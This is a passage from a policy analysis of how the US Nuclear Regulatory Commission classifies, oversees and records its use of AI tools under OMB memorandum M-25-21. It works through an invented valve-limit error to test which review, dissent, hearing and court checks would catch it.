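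Vought also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but nuclear licensing isn't among them. The nearest entries cover the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and the design, construction or testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. An NRC lawyer could argue that the agency does none of these things and only judges the companies that do. The entry on export control decisions fits the NRC's work better, because the agency licenses exports of reactor equipment and nuclear material.

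The list is less useful than it seems because the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official who concludes that a listed use isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

### Seven practices and a signature

For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven practices. The NRC has no tool that suggests colours for inspection findings, but if it built one, and classified it as high-impact, the practices might look like this:

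| Practice | For a tool that suggests inspection ratings |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Staff run it on old findings and compare its suggestions with the final ratings, including those that changed after a conference |
| Impact assessment | Staff document its purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and a colleague who didn't help develop it looks for gaps |
| Monitoring | Staff test it again when the supplier replaces the model or when plants start writing their reports differently |
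| Training and assessment | Risk analysts learn where this particular tool fails |
| Human oversight | The agency decides who can reject a suggestion, and adds a fail-safe where practicable |
| Human review and appeal | Companies use the existing process for contesting ratings |
| Feedback | Analysts and the public can comment on the tool |

Vought gives agencies wide discretion over how they do this. The training practice, for example, requires them to assess the tool's operators as well as train them. A seeded-error test would be a good way to do that, but a ten-question quiz would also formally meet the requirement.

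The person who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment, and this is the memorandum's main contribution to deciding who answers for the use of AI. Without that signature, only the accountable reviewer would answer for it, and the reviewer vouches for one technical finding and can't know how often the tool overlooks relevant documents. The official who signs vouches for the tool and should know how often this happens, but never sees the individual case. If a search misses an important pump test, the reviewer and the official can still blame each other, since the agency had approved the tool and the reviewer was supposed to check. Nobody has to sign for a tool that isn't high-impact.

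Vought encourages agencies to give the job of accepting risk to officials who answer for the outcome of the work. At the NRC that would mean someone in charge of licensing or inspection. A computing manager would be poorly suited to the job, because they can tell whether a chatbot is running but probably not whether it has confused a safety limit with an operating range.

Appeals transfer less well than the other practices. They are for people negatively affected by an AI-enabled decision. A company that is rated too severely clearly qualifies, and it already has an appeal process. People who live near a plant that is rated too mildly are also affected, but they are unlikely to know it.

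### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

A regulator may find it easier to stop using a faulty AI tool than to review the work already done with it. If the NRC found a serious fault in a drafting tool after staff had used it in 30 safety evaluations, the memorandum would require the agency to stop using the tool but not to reopen the evaluations. The agency's other duties might well lead it to reopen them, and reviewers could work quickly if each finding linked to its sources.

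A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew each waiver every year and must tell OMB within 30 days of granting one. The agency also publishes a summary.

Pilot projects are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can. Vought gives no maximum for scale or duration. The exemption makes sense, because an agency can't test a tool thoroughly without trying it. But Nakanishi's team tried its power-uprate tool on current applications, and even a small pilot of that kind can affect a real reactor licence.

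### A change of name

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, prompted the NRC's switch to the term "super intelligence", or SI. The order changes little except the name, and it doesn't alter the high-impact test or the seven practices. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it covers official documents other than statutes, uses the existing legal definition of AI, and doesn't require agencies to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

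Further changes could follow. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition and reported that departments were using both terms on the same web pages.

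A new definition could matter because M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different law, a defence act for fiscal 2019. Both current definitions clearly include language models. If Congress reserved "super intelligence" for systems that outperform people, and the safeguards then adopted the new term, they might no longer cover a simple classifier of event reports.

For now the order's main effect on the NRC is a change of terminology, which may cause minor confusion for anyone searching its documents. In nuclear engineering "SI" already stands for safety injection, the emergency system that pumps water into a reactor, and for the international system of units. The NRC has also been a little hasty in changing the term, and introduced an error into its own inventory. In January the inventory stated that AI was not a substitute for professional judgement, but by November the sentence began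 "S is not used as a substitute".

### Search, draft and rating

In the first case, a reviewer asks SimplifAI when the NRC has accepted reliance on containment pressure to protect emergency pumps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists searching an agency's own information among the common uses that agencies may report collectively. The reviewer still has to decide whether these pumps will work for 30 hours, and would base that decision on the pump tests, so the search results aren't a principal basis for the finding.

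That changes if the search finds no sign of trouble and the reviewer drops the subject. The lack of a result is then the main reason the reviewer doesn't ask the company for evidence. Vought recognises that this kind of risk exists even when software "silently declines to take an action" and nobody realises that a decision took place. But that passage describes how AI can cause harm and isn't part of the high-impact definition.

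A draft safety evaluation is harder to classify. OMB's list of common uses also includes first drafts of documents, but OMB requires agencies to report any high-impact use individually. Suppose that one reviewer works through the pump tests, reaches a conclusion and asks the tool to turn a page of notes into prose. Another has the tool read the application and write the finding and the reasons for it, then corrects a date and signs. In the second case, it's hard to name any basis for the decision other than the AI output. Both reviewers use the same software to produce the same type of document, so the NRC would have to classify each use of "SimplifAI" rather than the tool itself.

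An AI-suggested rating seems to be the clearest case of high-impact AI. A white finding brings an extra inspection and usually a notice of violation, which are material and legal effects. If staff started with the colour the tool suggested and looked for reasons to change it, the tool would be high-impact on any natural reading of the term.

But the AI could also influence a rating without suggesting one. In the invented pump case, a classifier's undercount turned a white finding green, even though a person chose the model, did the calculation and signed the result.

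### What counts as a principal basis

Vought doesn't define "principal basis", and the surrounding text supports both broad and narrow readings. AI need only be *a* principal basis, so a decision can have several, and a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Under a footnote, however, AI can be part of a process in one of the listed categories without being high-impact, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision.

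An agency can't treat an official's judgement as the basis for a decision merely because the official adopted the AI's output, since the sentence about human oversight would then have no effect. That reading would also exempt every tool the NRC has.

Alternatively, the agency could ask whether the decision would have been different without the AI. This criterion would cover the miscounted events, but in a close case it would also cover almost anything, including the spreadsheet and the analyst's choice of decimal places. It also can't be applied until after the decision, and the NRC has to classify a tool before deploying it because testing and the impact assessment come before deployment.

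A better test for a regulator is to cross out the AI output, along with every statement that rests on it alone, and see whether the remaining reasons support the decision. Safety evaluations already have to give reasons. An evaluation that relies on pump curves the reviewer examined would pass, but one that relies on a generated summary of the application would fail, as would the green finding, whose event count came from the classifier. The agency could apply this test to typical cases before deployment. The test works badly for omissions, because crossing out a search result doesn't reveal a passage the search missed.

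The NRC could also measure how much the tool influences analysts' ratings. Suppose analysts rate 100 borderline findings without help and match the tool's colour in 80 of them, while a similar group that sees the tool's suggestions matches it in 95. The suggestions changed at least 15 ratings. If the unaided group had matched in 93, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. The trial would need borderline findings because most inspection findings are green, and both groups would rate nearly all of those green whatever the tool suggested. The trial wouldn't show whether the analysts or the tool were right, but it would show whether the tool is advisory in practice.

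Agencies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, which saves them an assessment, a test programme and an official's signature. Under a very broad reading, staff would have to complete an impact assessment for every grammar check, and they would soon be using AI to do it. Vought wants safeguards in proportion to the risk. Based on the three graded tasks in the previous section, a reasonable line would exclude format checks and ordinary searches but include any AI output that supplies a finding on a safety limit, or the number that determines such a finding.

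### Who does what at the NRC

The NRC's arrangements grew out of a review that its chair ordered in October 2023. The NRC formed a small team from its computing and research offices, and later added a chief AI officer and a governance board.

The NRC (2025) set out responsibilities for its use of AI in a compliance plan last updated in September 2024 and still displayed the following January. Under the plan, twelve offices had seats on the AI Governance Board, including the reactor regulation, legal and regional offices. The board could ban a tool and reviewed the inventory of AI uses twice a year. A separate leadership council handled staffing and money. Each tool had an IT service manager, who was responsible for the minimum safeguards and reported to the chief AI officer.

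That plan responded to M-24-10, which M-25-21 has since replaced, but parts of it are still instructive. The NRC saw no need for waivers and had no criteria for granting them. If a tool didn't comply, the NRC would stop using it and try to fix it or, failing that, find another way to do the job. Its main reassurance about harmful AI reaching the public was that it didn't expect to deploy any AI-enabled technology to the public. That reassurance is incomplete, because a regulator's AI can affect people who never use it. People who live near a reactor, for example, are affected by the safety findings that SimplifAI helps to write.

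The NRC published a new compliance plan on 30 September 2025, a day after its strategic plan. The NRC Office of the Inspector General records that the agency issued rules of behaviour for generative AI in May 2025. Flanders' strategic plan promised to divide roles more clearly in the governance framework and to review the policies regularly.

The NRC also has a steering committee, which it has since merged with its work on data. The committee's stated purpose is to prepare for AI in "NRC-regulated activities", meaning mainly the plants and other facilities that the agency oversees. It is not the body that supervises the agency's own chatbot.

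The chief AI officer has the most awkward role, because M-25-21 requires the same person to promote AI across the agency, oversee compliance, decide on waivers and keep the inventory. The officer can overrule a colleague who says that a tool isn't high-impact, but has little to gain from doing so. A similar conflict was part of the reason Congress abolished the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AI officer's conflict is far smaller, and the independent reviewer of each impact assessment offers some protection, but that reviewer works for the same agency and under the same deadlines.

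### Does the NRC have any high-impact AI?

Flanders' strategic plan refers to "a set of high-impact AI use cases" that the agency is building or already using. Read literally, that phrase would mean that all seven practices apply to the NRC's tools.

The plan most likely uses "high-impact" as managers do, to mean valuable. The AI uses shown on the same page include summarizing international trip reports and sorting emails by priority. Sorting email is on OMB's list of common uses, and a trip report could not reasonably be called a principal basis for a decision on public safety. The wording is unfortunate because the plan was written to meet the requirements of M-25-21, where the same phrase triggers legal duties.

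The NRC's AI inventory should show whether SimplifAI is classified as high-impact. OMB's list of inventory fields includes the question "Is the AI use case high-impact?" For fully deployed high-impact uses, agencies must also report whether they have tested the tool, completed an impact assessment, obtained an independent review and set up an appeal process. The NRC's *How We Are Using SI*, the web version of its inventory, has columns for the tool's identity, name, summary and stage of development, but none for impact. The public therefore can't tell from it whether the NRC classified SimplifAI as high-impact, decided that it wasn't, or never considered the question.

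Other agencies have been plainer about their high-impact uses of AI. Government Executive (2026) reported that federal agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact in their 2025 inventories. The National Archives says it has no high-impact uses and expects few (NARA, 2025). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small body that oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites, promises in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (DNFSB, 2025) to identify uses that are high-impact for public safety and to put extra safeguards in place before starting them.

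OMB distinguishes AI uses in development, pilots, deployed uses and retired ones. The NRC's chief data officer told FedScoop that most of the agency's uses were still pilots in March, but none of the four inventory entries is listed as a pilot, and their stages haven't changed since January. Deployed tools must follow the seven practices, which pilots can skip. If the power-uprate tool is a pilot inside a deployed chatbot, outsiders can't see which rules the NRC applies to it.

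The NRC may have perfectly good answers. A one-line statement of each tool's classification, with the reason, would supply them at almost no cost.

### What the inspector general has examined

The inspector general could check the classification independently, and has listed AI among the NRC's management challenges for some years. An NRC report for fiscal 2023 lists AI because of its effect on nuclear safety and security. The December 2025 assessment focuses more on the agency's own tools. It pairs AI with information security, calls for a framework for how the agency identifies, develops and introduces AI uses, and warns that wider adoption brings new vulnerabilities.

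The inspector general, Robert Feitel, wrote that the challenges on this list are areas for managers to focus on and don't necessarily indicate problems. His assessment records what the NRC has done about AI, such as publishing plans, holding a symposium and deploying SimplifAI. It doesn't mention an audit of the AI tools, or any test of how accurate they are or how well reviewers check them.

An auditor could begin such an audit with 20 recent safety evaluations rather than with the technology, ask which parts a tool had drafted, and see whether the reviewers could explain them. The inspector general's office complicates this because the 2024 compliance plan gave it a seat on the AI Governance Board. The office may only have observed, but an auditor should be wary of taking part in decisions it may later have to examine. The White House's proposed budget cut for the office would make any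 new audit less likely.

### When must a person decide?

M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable for" a high-impact use, wording flexible enough to let some systems act alone. It has no general rule that a person must take the final decision. At the NRC, that rule comes from the laws and delegations that determine who may issue a licence.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is more explicit. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of officials who make administrative decisions, so an agency can't avoid it by calling a tool advisory. Advisory tools are where the American definition causes the most trouble. The agency completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, according to how serious its effects are and how hard they would be to reverse. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels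 I and II, but a person has to make the final decision at levels III and IV. AI that helped to decide whether a reactor could operate would presumably score near the top.

The directive appears to bind the country's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. It applies to departments as defined in the Financial Administration Act, which include a class of public corporations to which the commission belongs. Canada's nuclear law also requires the commission to use its own judgement, since it may issue a licence only if, in its opinion, the applicant is qualified and will adequately protect health, safety and the environment.

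Britain has no similar scale for its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). General government guidance on AI favours meaningful human control. Data protection law limits wholly automated decisions about individuals, so it has little bearing on decisions about reactor companies. The inspectors' powers impose a firmer requirement, because an ONR inspector can order a company to correct a breach when the inspector is of the opinion that there is one, and software can't hold an opinion for this purpose.

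In France the limit is partly constitutional. The Constitutional Council held in 2018 that an administration can't base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without the administration's control and validation. The case concerned personal data, and it is less certain how far the principle applies to decisions about companies. The French nuclear regulator has stayed well within that limit in its use of AI. Its inspectors send each site a letter after an inspection, and AI helps staff search thousands of these letters for recurring problems. Staff decide where to inspect next, but the tool could still steer their attention towards familiar faults.

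These rules all identify who has to decide, but they are much less specific about what that person must do first. A Canadian commissioner, a British inspector and an American branch chief could each satisfy the law after reading a summary that left out the one bad pump test. Canada's directive comes closest to addressing this, because it sets requirements for the assisting tool as well as for the person who decides.

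### Principles written for plants

International work on nuclear AI won't fill that gap soon, since most of it concerns AI in the plants. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles are for companies that develop and use such systems. The regulators advise them to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed, build on established safety engineering, pay attention to the people who work with the AI, and manage the system throughout its life.

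The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance is likewise mainly for the industry that deploys AI. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries with nuclear programmes, has a project called RegLab, where regulators and companies can work through a new technology before anyone seeks approval for it. Regulators may learn a good deal about AI there, but the technology under discussion belongs to the companies. The European Union's AI Act similarly treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in supplying electricity, but doesn't list reviewing a reactor application as a high-risk use.

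Some of the advice for plants would suit a regulator's office, particularly its attention to people. Its emphasis on the AI's autonomy would not, because a chatbot that can't act on its own can still put a wrong limit into a safety evaluation. If a company's AI misjudges a valve, the company's engineers and then the regulator can catch the mistake, whereas the same misjudgement by the regulator's AI would happen at the last of those checks.

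The main exception is the NRC's joint framework with its French and German partners, which is about oversight work itself. It could set a common standard for the evidence a regulator needs before relying on a language-processing tool.

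## The decision record, dissent and challenge from outside

The rules on AI mostly leave open what an official must do before signing a decision, but American courts have been ruling on that question since the 1930s. A court can set aside an NRC decision that lacks good reasons, but only after the decision is made and only if somebody sues. By then, the reviewer's colleagues and an expert committee have had a chance to find errors, and there may also have been a hearing.

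An invented example shows what each of them could catch. A company applies for a combined licence, a single approval to build and operate a reactor. Its accident analysis assumes that an emergency cooling valve opens within 12 seconds. The manufacturer rates the valve for opening times of up to 15 seconds, and a prototype took 13.5 seconds in a test. An AI tool drafts part of the safety evaluation and wrongly treats the manufacturer's rating as the safety limit: "The valve opened in 13.5 seconds, within the limit of 15." The three figures are in different chapters of the application, and the draft's citations are real. The reviewer opens the test report, confirms the 13.5 and signs. But the valve is 1.5 seconds too slow for the accident analysis, which is meant to show that the core stays cool.

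### What courts require of a decision

Congress gave the Commission the power to license reactors. The Commission delegates much of that power to officials in named positions and has delegated none of it to an AI tool.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the general standard for review, which requires a court to set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The court normally judges this on the record the agency had when it decided. The Supreme Court explained the standard in the State Farm case of 1983, which concerned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data, explain how the facts led to its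 choice, and not ignore an important part of the problem. The valve finding fails this test because the evaluation omits the 12 seconds.

Courts usually give the NRC more leeway than that on technical questions. In the Baltimore Gas case, also from 1983, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's assumption that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release nothing significant into the environment. The justices said that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact. A judge would therefore defer to NRC engineers on whether 12 seconds is fast enough, but has no reason to defer on whether the analysis assumes 12 seconds or 15. But the sentence about the valve looks like expert judgement, so a judge who reads only the evaluation would probably accept it.

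The Morgan cases, four Supreme Court decisions between 1936 and 1941 about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, concern the official who signs a decision. In the first, the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence, though subordinates may sift and analyse it first. In the last, the Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have been questioned in court about how he had studied the record. In a 1971 case, the Court allowed such questions if there is strong evidence of bad faith, or if the agency made no findings at the time that could explain its decision.

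Under these cases, a branch chief can safely rely on a reviewer's analysis. It is less clear whether an AI summary counts as sifting by a subordinate, because a chief can ask a human reviewer why 15 seconds is the limit and hold that person to the answer. The safer reading is that the summary is one of the reviewer's aids and that an official must still consider the evidence behind it. Under the last Morgan case, however, a challenger can seldom find out whether anyone did. The law thus presumes that officials engage with the evidence and gives outsiders little means of checking, even though automation bias weakens that engagement.

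### ChatGPT and 1,400 cancelled grants

The most useful recent ruling on AI in a federal decision is Judge Colleen McMahon's (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which concerns cancelled humanities grants. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, cancelled more than 1,400 of the Endowment's grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon recounts that one staff member gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The staff member didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

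The cancellation letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chairman, but he hadn't typed the signature and didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When lawyers later showed him some of ChatGPT's reasons, he agreed that they didn't support the cancellations.

SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* reports that the government's lawyers described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step". McMahon held that once officials adopt a tool's classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own. She found the cancellations unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's authority. She did not rule on whether they were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the case doesn't settle how carefully an official must check AI output. It is also an extreme case compared with NRC review, where specialists working under delegated authority read the applications.

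The dispute over the record is closer to the NRC's situation. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record, and none mentioned AI. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025), McMahon found in December that this record was far from complete and ordered a proper search. In her view, the record includes everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. It tried to withhold some as privileged, but the following February McMahon (2026) rejected its claims over all 96 documents still in dispute.

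Some officials had also used the messaging app Signal and set their messages to delete automatically. McMahon declined to impose sanctions, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages. The plaintiffs were fortunate that the prompt and the answers had survived in spreadsheets, but a reviewer's exchange with a chatbot may leave no such copy.

### Prompts, drafts and model versions

No general rule requires an agency to keep every prompt. The Federal Records Act covers information that an agency records during public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of its decisions. Under National Archives regulations, staff must keep a working draft if they circulated it to colleagues for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain a decision. They can usually delete other drafts once they no longer need them.

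These tests work better for paper documents than for chatbot exchanges. If the reviewer sent the AI draft about the valve to the branch chief with comments, the draft probably counts as a record. The prompt that produced it may never have left the reviewer's screen, although it could show whether the reviewer asked for "the safety limit" or just "the limit". Staff would also need to know the model version to repeat the question later under the same conditions. Even then they might get a different answer, so they need to save the output too.

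A sensible file for each safety finding would hold the prompt, the retrieved passages, the output, the model version and the reviewer's changes. Storage is a weak objection, since 400 findings at 50 kilobytes each would take up only 20 megabytes. A stronger objection is that reviewers may ask fewer naive questions, which are often the useful ones, if they know every question is on file. The agency could reduce that problem by saving the exchanges behind findings and letting staff delete the rest.

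An agency can keep a document without making it public. Under the Freedom of Information Act, it may withhold drafts and recommendations that came before a decision if it can foresee harm from releasing them, but it must generally release facts that it can separate from the advice. An AI-drafted finding would probably get the same protection as a junior engineer's draft. A list of the documents the tool retrieved is closer to plain fact. If the final evaluation expressly adopts an AI analysis as its reasoning, the analysis loses that protection.

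Deliberative drafts are often missing from the court record too. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2019 that they don't belong in the record unless a challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour. Someone challenging the valve finding would therefore get the application and the final evaluation, but perhaps not the AI draft. Not having the draft matters little for this error, because the published documents contain all three numbers. The draft would matter more to the NRC, which would want to know whether the tool had made the same mistake in other evaluations.

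The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned in a 2020 statement on AI that people may give these systems too much responsibility and miss their mistakes. In 2024 it recommended that agencies using algorithmic tools in enforcement tell a regulated company when a tool provided a meaningful basis for an action. The NRC could do that with one sentence in a letter about an inspection rating, which would help the company contest the rating.

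### An explanation written afterwards

Since 1943 the Supreme Court has required agencies to defend a decision on the reasons they gave when they made it. If someone sued over the valve and an NRC lawyer used a language model to write a better justification, the court should disregard it, however convincing. The court could send the matter back to the NRC, which could then make a new decision with new reasons.

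An explanation written after the reviewer has reached a conclusion but before anyone signs is harder to deal with. It satisfies the timing rule, and people wrote such explanations long before AI. But a language model can generate an argument in a minute that 13.5 seconds is acceptable, or an equally fluent one that it is not.

Courts occasionally examine whether such an explanation is genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. That evidence was unusually strong, and a reviewer who trusts a bad draft isn't hiding anything. A judge could therefore find the explanation of the valve test sincere, timely and well written even though its central number is wrong.

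The duty to give reasons protects against this kind of error only if the reasons are specific. "The valve opens within the limit" is too general. "The accident analysis in chapter 15 assumes 12 seconds" is a claim that a colleague can check, and a reviewer who had to write it would probably have noticed the mistake.

### Disagreeing from inside

The branch chief is the first person who can question the finished passage. A chief who compares it with the test report will find the correct 13.5, so has to ask where the 15 came from. An agency lawyer would look for a finding and a reason, and the passage has both. An engineer from the branch that reviews accident analysis might recognise the mistake at once, if someone sends the passage there.

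Most such mistakes need no formal procedure, because the engineer tells the reviewer, who corrects the number. The NRC's formal routes matter when a colleague or manager won't change the text. An employee with a role in a document can file a non-concurrence before the official signs it. The employee writes down the objection, the responsible managers reply in writing, and the signing official has to consider both. The exchange stays on file and can become public.

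After the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of staff who weren't involved examines it, normally including one member the employee suggested. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Neither procedure automatically stops a licence.

New research had raised the estimates of how strongly nearby faults could shake the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Michael Peck, once the NRC's senior resident inspector there, argued that the company had to compare the new estimates with a stricter design limit than the one it was using. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013. The review panel and the managers disagreed with him in 2014. The case shows that an inspector can make the agency give a written answer to a question about a safety limit, although the process took a long time.

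A reviewer who disagrees with an AI draft of their own evaluation can write something else. The formal routes become useful when someone else has adopted the output as their position. If a tool puts the valve section in the lowest review category and the project manager agrees, the valve specialist could file a non-concurrence on a document that relies on that choice. If the specialist found the same confusion of ratings and limits in four evaluations, a differing professional opinion could challenge the agency's decision to use the tool for such work. Saved prompts and outputs would make that case much stronger, since managers could otherwise blame the errors on careless reviewers.

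Both procedures depend on an employee noticing the error and being willing to spend time on it. If colleagues all read the same fluent passage, they may all miss the error and so not dissent.

### A committee with a shorter agenda

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can question the whole design but can't veto a licence. In 1956 it found too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor planned near Detroit, could operate safely. The Atomic Energy Commission granted the construction permit anyway. Two of the plant's 103 fuel assemblies later melted after it reached full power, though no radiation escaped (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). In 1957 Congress established the committee in law and made its reports on reactor applications public. Since then, its influence has come largely from stating its doubts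 publicly.

The committee now has influence over fewer subjects. The NRC Office of the Inspector General notes that Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. By December 2025 the NRC had limited the committee's reviews to "novel and noteworthy issues", and the November 2026 rule narrowed its role further.

Longstreth and colleagues, who favour moderate reform of the NRC, also want the committee to concentrate on novel and high-risk issues. This makes sense for familiar designs, because a few outside experts add little by rereading routine chapters that dozens of staff have reviewed. But someone has to decide what is novel before the committee reviews the design. A list of NuScale's novel features would probably have included its cooling system, but perhaps not the boron problem that members pursued.

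Our valve is an ordinary one, so it probably wouldn't be on the list. To find the error, a member would need to compare the accident analysis with the test result. They would come across both if they traced an accident through the plant minute by minute, but a member who read the staff's summary of emergency cooling would learn only that the valve passed.

### The hearing that moved to the front

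The law requires the NRC to hold a hearing on every application to build a reactor, even if nobody objects. Congress added this requirement in 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. For decades the NRC used these hearings to check whether its staff's finished review was good enough. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) ended that practice on 8 June.

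| | Earlier practice | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the staff's review | About 30 days after the application goes on the docket |
| In charge | The commissioners or a licensing board | NRC staff, with a facilitator and at least one senior manager |
| Purpose | To check the staff's review | To inform the public and hear its views |
| Public's role | Reading the hearing documents | Speaking for up to five minutes each, and sending written comments |
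| Result | A ruling on whether the review was adequate | A transcript and a summary with answers to questions |

The public comment period lasts up to three hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). At five minutes each, at most 36 people can speak. People who live near a site may know things that aren't in the application, such as which road floods every spring, and it's better for reviewers to hear them at the start.

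The NRC points out that Congress never required a check on the staff's review, and that the agency no longer promotes nuclear power. It also expects many new applications and wants staff to spend their time on reviews. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says that holding hearings earlier gives the public more insight into licensing. Longstreth and colleagues would abolish mandatory hearings, as would a bill that ExchangeMonitor describes in *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026).

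Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group in Pennsylvania, objects that the independent check has disappeared and that the new hearing produces no findings (*NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*). The old hearings sometimes changed a licence. In 2012, when the commissioners approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, they added a condition on inspecting and testing the explosive-driven valves in the reactors' emergency cooling systems.

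Supporters of the change can fairly point out that such interventions were rare. But the commissioners might have found few problems because the reviews were good, or because they relied on the staff's own account of the reviews. The number of interventions can't show which explanation is right, just as a high acceptance rate can't show whether reviewers are checking an AI tool's work.

The NRC claims that another formal check is unnecessary because staff already consult the commissioners and the advisory committee on significant new issues. This is a weaker part of its case because the agency has been narrowing the committee's work at the same time. Each check can look redundant as long as the others remain, so the NRC should judge them together.

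The new hearing takes place before the staff write their evaluation, so it can't catch the valve error. A speaker could notice that the prototype was too slow, but only by comparing two technical chapters in the first weeks. The old hearing might well have missed the error too. A commissioner would have had to ask where the 15-second limit came from, and a summary of the review would have given no reason to ask. Some managers may have rechecked the numbers beforehand because they knew commissioners might ask such questions, but that is hard to prove.

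Enrichment plants are an exception. Morgan Lewis notes that the law requires a more formal, on-the-record hearing for them, and that the new policy doesn't affect this requirement. So the enrichment application on which the NRC tried its own AI tool must still have a kind of hearing that a new reactor no longer gets.

### Contesting an application

People with a direct stake in a project can also ask for a contested hearing before a licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts. They normally have 60 days from the NRC's notice to file. They must show how the project could affect them, identify a specific defect in the application, and support their claim with facts or an expert's opinion. If the board accepts the claim, both sides present evidence on it. The hearing is the check most likely to expose the valve error, because an opposing expert would have a reason to look for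 the source of the limit.

Safety disputes, however, are usually about the company's application, and the board won't hear a complaint that the staff reviewed it badly. To win, an opponent would have to argue that the prototype took 13.5 seconds when the company's own analysis allows 12, not that a chatbot wrote the evaluation. The timing claim is strong, but if the opponent discovers the problem only when the evaluation appears a year later, the board may reject the claim as late because the figures were in the application from the start.

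The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a rule proposed on 3 March, would speed up contested licensing hearings. The NRC argues that past cases took much longer than its new licensing deadlines allow, and that it can shorten hearings while keeping them fair. The law firm Orrick considers the proposal a meaningful improvement but expects the results to depend on how the agency carries it out (*NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings*, 2026). Delay is costly for applicants, and a weak objection shouldn't hold up a reactor, but shorter schedules are harder on a local group that has to find a valve expert than on a company that employs several.

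AI could help reduce this imbalance. A local group could have a language model list every opening time in the application with its source, and see 12, 13.5 and 15 in one table within an hour. The model might also confuse the limit with the rating, so the group would still need an engineer to read the pages, but the engineer would know where to start.

### After the licence

A challenger who loses before the NRC has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* that only parties to the licensing proceeding can do this, generally the applicant and anyone the NRC has allowed to intervene. Texas and a local landowner had opposed a storage site for spent fuel but weren't parties, so they couldn't challenge its licence. Someone who first reads about the valve in the published evaluation usually won't be a party either. Anyone the NRC refused to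 admit as a party can ask a court to review that refusal.

If a party does raise the point, a court could see the problem from two pages, one giving 12 seconds and the other 13.5. It could send the licence back to the NRC without ruling on any engineering question. The judges don't search the record themselves, so the party's lawyers have to point them to those pages.

Anyone can petition the NRC to act on an existing licence, even if they were not a party to the proceeding. The petition needs only the same two pages, but courts rarely review a refusal. Otherwise, the next chance to catch the problem comes when the plant is complete. Before it can operate, the company must show that important equipment meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. If the valve's limit there is 12 seconds, the test will reveal the problem, though fixing it by then is expensive. But if someone has copied the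 15 seconds from the evaluation into the licence, an inspector will measure 13.5 seconds and pass the valve.
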